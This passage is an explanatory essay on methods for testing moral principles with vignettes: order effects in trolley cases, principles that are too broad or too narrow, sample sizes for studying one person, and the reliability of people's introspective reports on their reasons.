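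Verdicts on the loop also vary with the context in which people consider the case, as Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found in *Putting the Trolley in Order*. They argue that this undermines the verdicts' value as evidence. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) found a largely one-way pattern, in which only verdicts on acts that people normally accept shifted, and only straight after a case in which the act seems unacceptable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that order affected professional philosophers' verdicts on such pairs as much as other people's. An experimenter who wants to use the loop to decide between principles should therefore give it to people who have not just read about the footbridge.

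A case that separates two principles can also count against both. When the agent drops the man from the footbridge with a remote switch, the man's body stops the trolley and nobody uses personal force. The same is true of the loop case. A theory based only on means and personal force therefore predicts the same verdict on both cases, but Greene acknowledges in a later essay that people judge them differently. This may be because the agent acts on the trolley in the loop case and on the victim in the footbridge case.

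These experiments can show which principle fits people's verdicts, but not which principle is correct. Thomson gave up the principle about means because she was sure of her verdict on the loop case, but someone surer of the principle could give up the verdict instead. Greene suggests that our sensitivity to the distinction between means and side effects may reflect the limits of our minds rather than a deep moral truth.

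### Principles that are too broad or too narrow

A principle can name the right kind of feature but cover too many cases or too few. Suppose a language model proposes "it is wrong to lie to a friend". An experimenter writes 50 pairs of stories in which someone lies to a friend in one and tells the truth in the other, and the verdict "wrong" is far more common for the lies. The principle passes, but all 50 pairs are about friends and outright lies because the experimenter followed the principle's wording.

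The table compares it with a rival on four invented cases. The last column shows what the judges would say.

| Case | "It is wrong to lie to a friend" | "It is wrong to deceive anyone" | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia lies to a friend about why she missed his birthday | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mia lies to a stranger about the brakes on a bicycle she is selling | No objection | Wrong | Wrong |
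| Mia misleads a friend with a carefully chosen truth | No objection | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mia tells a friend at poker that she has a terrible hand, and she has a good one | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |

The original principle is too narrow because it leaves out strangers and misleading truths. Both principles are too broad because they cover poker. "It is wrong to deceive someone who has not agreed to a game of deception" fits all four cases.

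The two errors need different pairs. To test whether a principle is too narrow, the experimenter edits the feature outside the principle's stated range, for example by having Mia lie to a stranger or tell him the truth. If verdicts still change, the principle is too narrow. To test whether a principle is too broad, the experimenter looks inside the range for unusual settings where the edit might not change the verdict.

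People are bad at finding such settings for a principle they believe, so someone who holds a rival principle should write some of the pairs. The earlier finding that physical contact makes harm worse held up until researchers who suspected that personal force mattered instead wrote a version with a pole. Thomson similarly devised the loop case while looking for problems with the idea of using people. A researcher with a list of induced principles could give each one to several writers, ask them for cases where they think it fails, and record their predictions before collecting any verdicts. Language models could also write rival principles from the same data, and the researcher could look for cases where the lists imply different verdicts. Even so, researchers can only compare a principle with rivals that someone has thought of.

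### From a group to one person

An average effect may come from a small part of the group. In the 42-country data, approval was 9 points lower for the loop than for the side track. If we treat the country averages as one population, at least 9% of people accepted the side track but rejected the loop, and at most 28% did, because only 28% rejected the loop. So for at least 72% of people, the loop did not turn approval into disapproval. "People object to using someone as a means" would poorly describe most of them, at least when the agent only has to throw a switch.

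Finding out whether one person follows a principle takes many verdicts from that person. Suppose that, on borderline stories, a judge says "wrong" 70% of the time with a feature and 30% without it. Then 49% of her pairs will flip in the predicted direction (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% in the opposite direction (0.3 × 0.3). The table gives the approximate number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a coin-toss test at the 5% level.

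| "Wrong" with the feature | "Wrong" without it | Pairs needed | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 15 | 30 |
| 70% | 30% | 30 | 60 |
| 60% | 40% | 110 | 220 |
| 55% | 45% | 410 | 820 |

At 20 stories per session, 220 verdicts would take 11 sessions. People get tired and answer carelessly, which adds chance flips. They also notice what the stories have in common and try to be consistent, as Hauser and colleagues' participants apparently did. Spreading the versions over weeks reduces this problem, but the person's views may change in the meantime.

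A factorial design is more practical, since about 200 verdicts would be enough to detect a 20-point effect for each feature. Researchers can also reduce the number of verdicts needed from each person by using a statistical model that combines that person's answers with everyone else's. But the model assumes that the person resembles the others, which may be what the researchers are trying to find out.

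Language models don't get tired, so these numbers are easy to reach when the judge is a model.

### Asking people for their reasons

Asking people what moved them would be much easier than testing principles with vignettes, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that the answers are often wrong. In their view, people infer the causes of their judgments from shared ideas about what usually causes such judgments, rather than observing them.

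In their most famous study, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

Another study used something close to a minimal pair. In it, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Only some versions included a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the average emotional impact, which varied by less than 0.1 points on a seven-point scale between versions. But 86% of the students who had read the passage said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect when shown it, so the readers' reports contained little that an outsider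 could not have guessed.

Greene, drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, applies the lesson of the stocking study to moral judgment. If moral judgments work the same way, people's written reasons will mostly repeat common ideas about morality, and a language model that induces principles from those reasons will learn those ideas.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be accurate when a cause is both noticeable and plausible, but thought that even these reports come from applying a theory that happens to be correct. They also said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies are a poor guide to how often people are wrong in general. However, their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

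Critics have challenged the argument on several grounds. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that the review of earlier research was selective and that the new data might reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, objected that position may not have caused the stocking choices. People may have looked from left to right and followed a rule such as "if the next pair is as good as the last, take the next pair". Their choices would then have resulted from the rule, and the question about position would have asked about the wrong cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that the sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

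A philosopher's commentary on Newell and Shanks adds that people choosing among identical stockings have no good reason for their choice, so any reason they report will be wrong. Testing introspection this way is like testing colour vision in the dark. The commentary applies the same warning to moral psychology, where researchers often ask people to justify verdicts on hard or marginal cases. Trolley cases are hard, so people's failure to state the principle about means and side effects may be weak evidence of how well they can explain their verdicts on ordinary broken promises.

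The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Each participant made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that varied on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers correlated these reports with the weights they estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the first task had predicted 0.44.

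These correlations could still come from shared theories, or from people noticing their own choices. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. Observers did worse than the unpaid people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Observers demographically similar to the chooser did no better than the rest. This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that an outsider cannot see.

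However, the participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they could see the nine attributes. Nisbett and Wilson would also have expected people to report noticeable, plausible causes fairly accurately, though not more accurately than observers. The study did not ask about influences such as position on the screen, and it did not involve moral judgments. Accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own insight did not predict it, so a researcher has to test a person's choices to know whether to trust their explanation.

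### When people reject the principle that fits them

Suppose a person gives harsher ratings whenever the agent touches the victim but denies that touching matters, as some of Cushman and colleagues' participants did. Is "harm is worse with physical contact" her principle?

On one view, the principle does state her reason, at least as a description of what moves her. It correctly predicts how her verdicts change, and her denial shows only that she doesn't know what moves her or wishes something else did. Most experiments in this field are about principles in this sense.

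On another view, a person's reason must be something she takes to count for or against the act. If she rejects the influence of contact once she notices it, then contact is a bias in her judgment, much like the position of the stockings. Her actual principle may be "harm is wrong however it happens", which she applies imperfectly. Some philosophers go further and hold that explaining an action by a person's reasons is not causal explanation. If so, no experiment on causes could show what her reasons were. The commentary on Newell and Shanks instead treats psychological experiments as relevant to philosophical claims about reasons.

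Which view matters more depends on what the principle is used for. To predict her next verdict, a researcher needs to know how contact influences her, whether or not she approves of that influence. But a list of principles meant to represent her should not include one that she rejects.

An experimenter can collect evidence about both. After the participant has judged all the stories, the experimenter can show her a pair on which her verdicts differed, point out that the stories differ in contact, and ask whether she stands by both verdicts. If she changes one to match the other, she probably does not accept contact as a reason. She might also change it just to seem consistent, so the experimenter should include a few pairs that differ in something she surely accepts as a reason, such as whether anyone was hurt. If she makes those verdicts match too, her revisions are weak evidence about whether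 she accepts contact as a reason.
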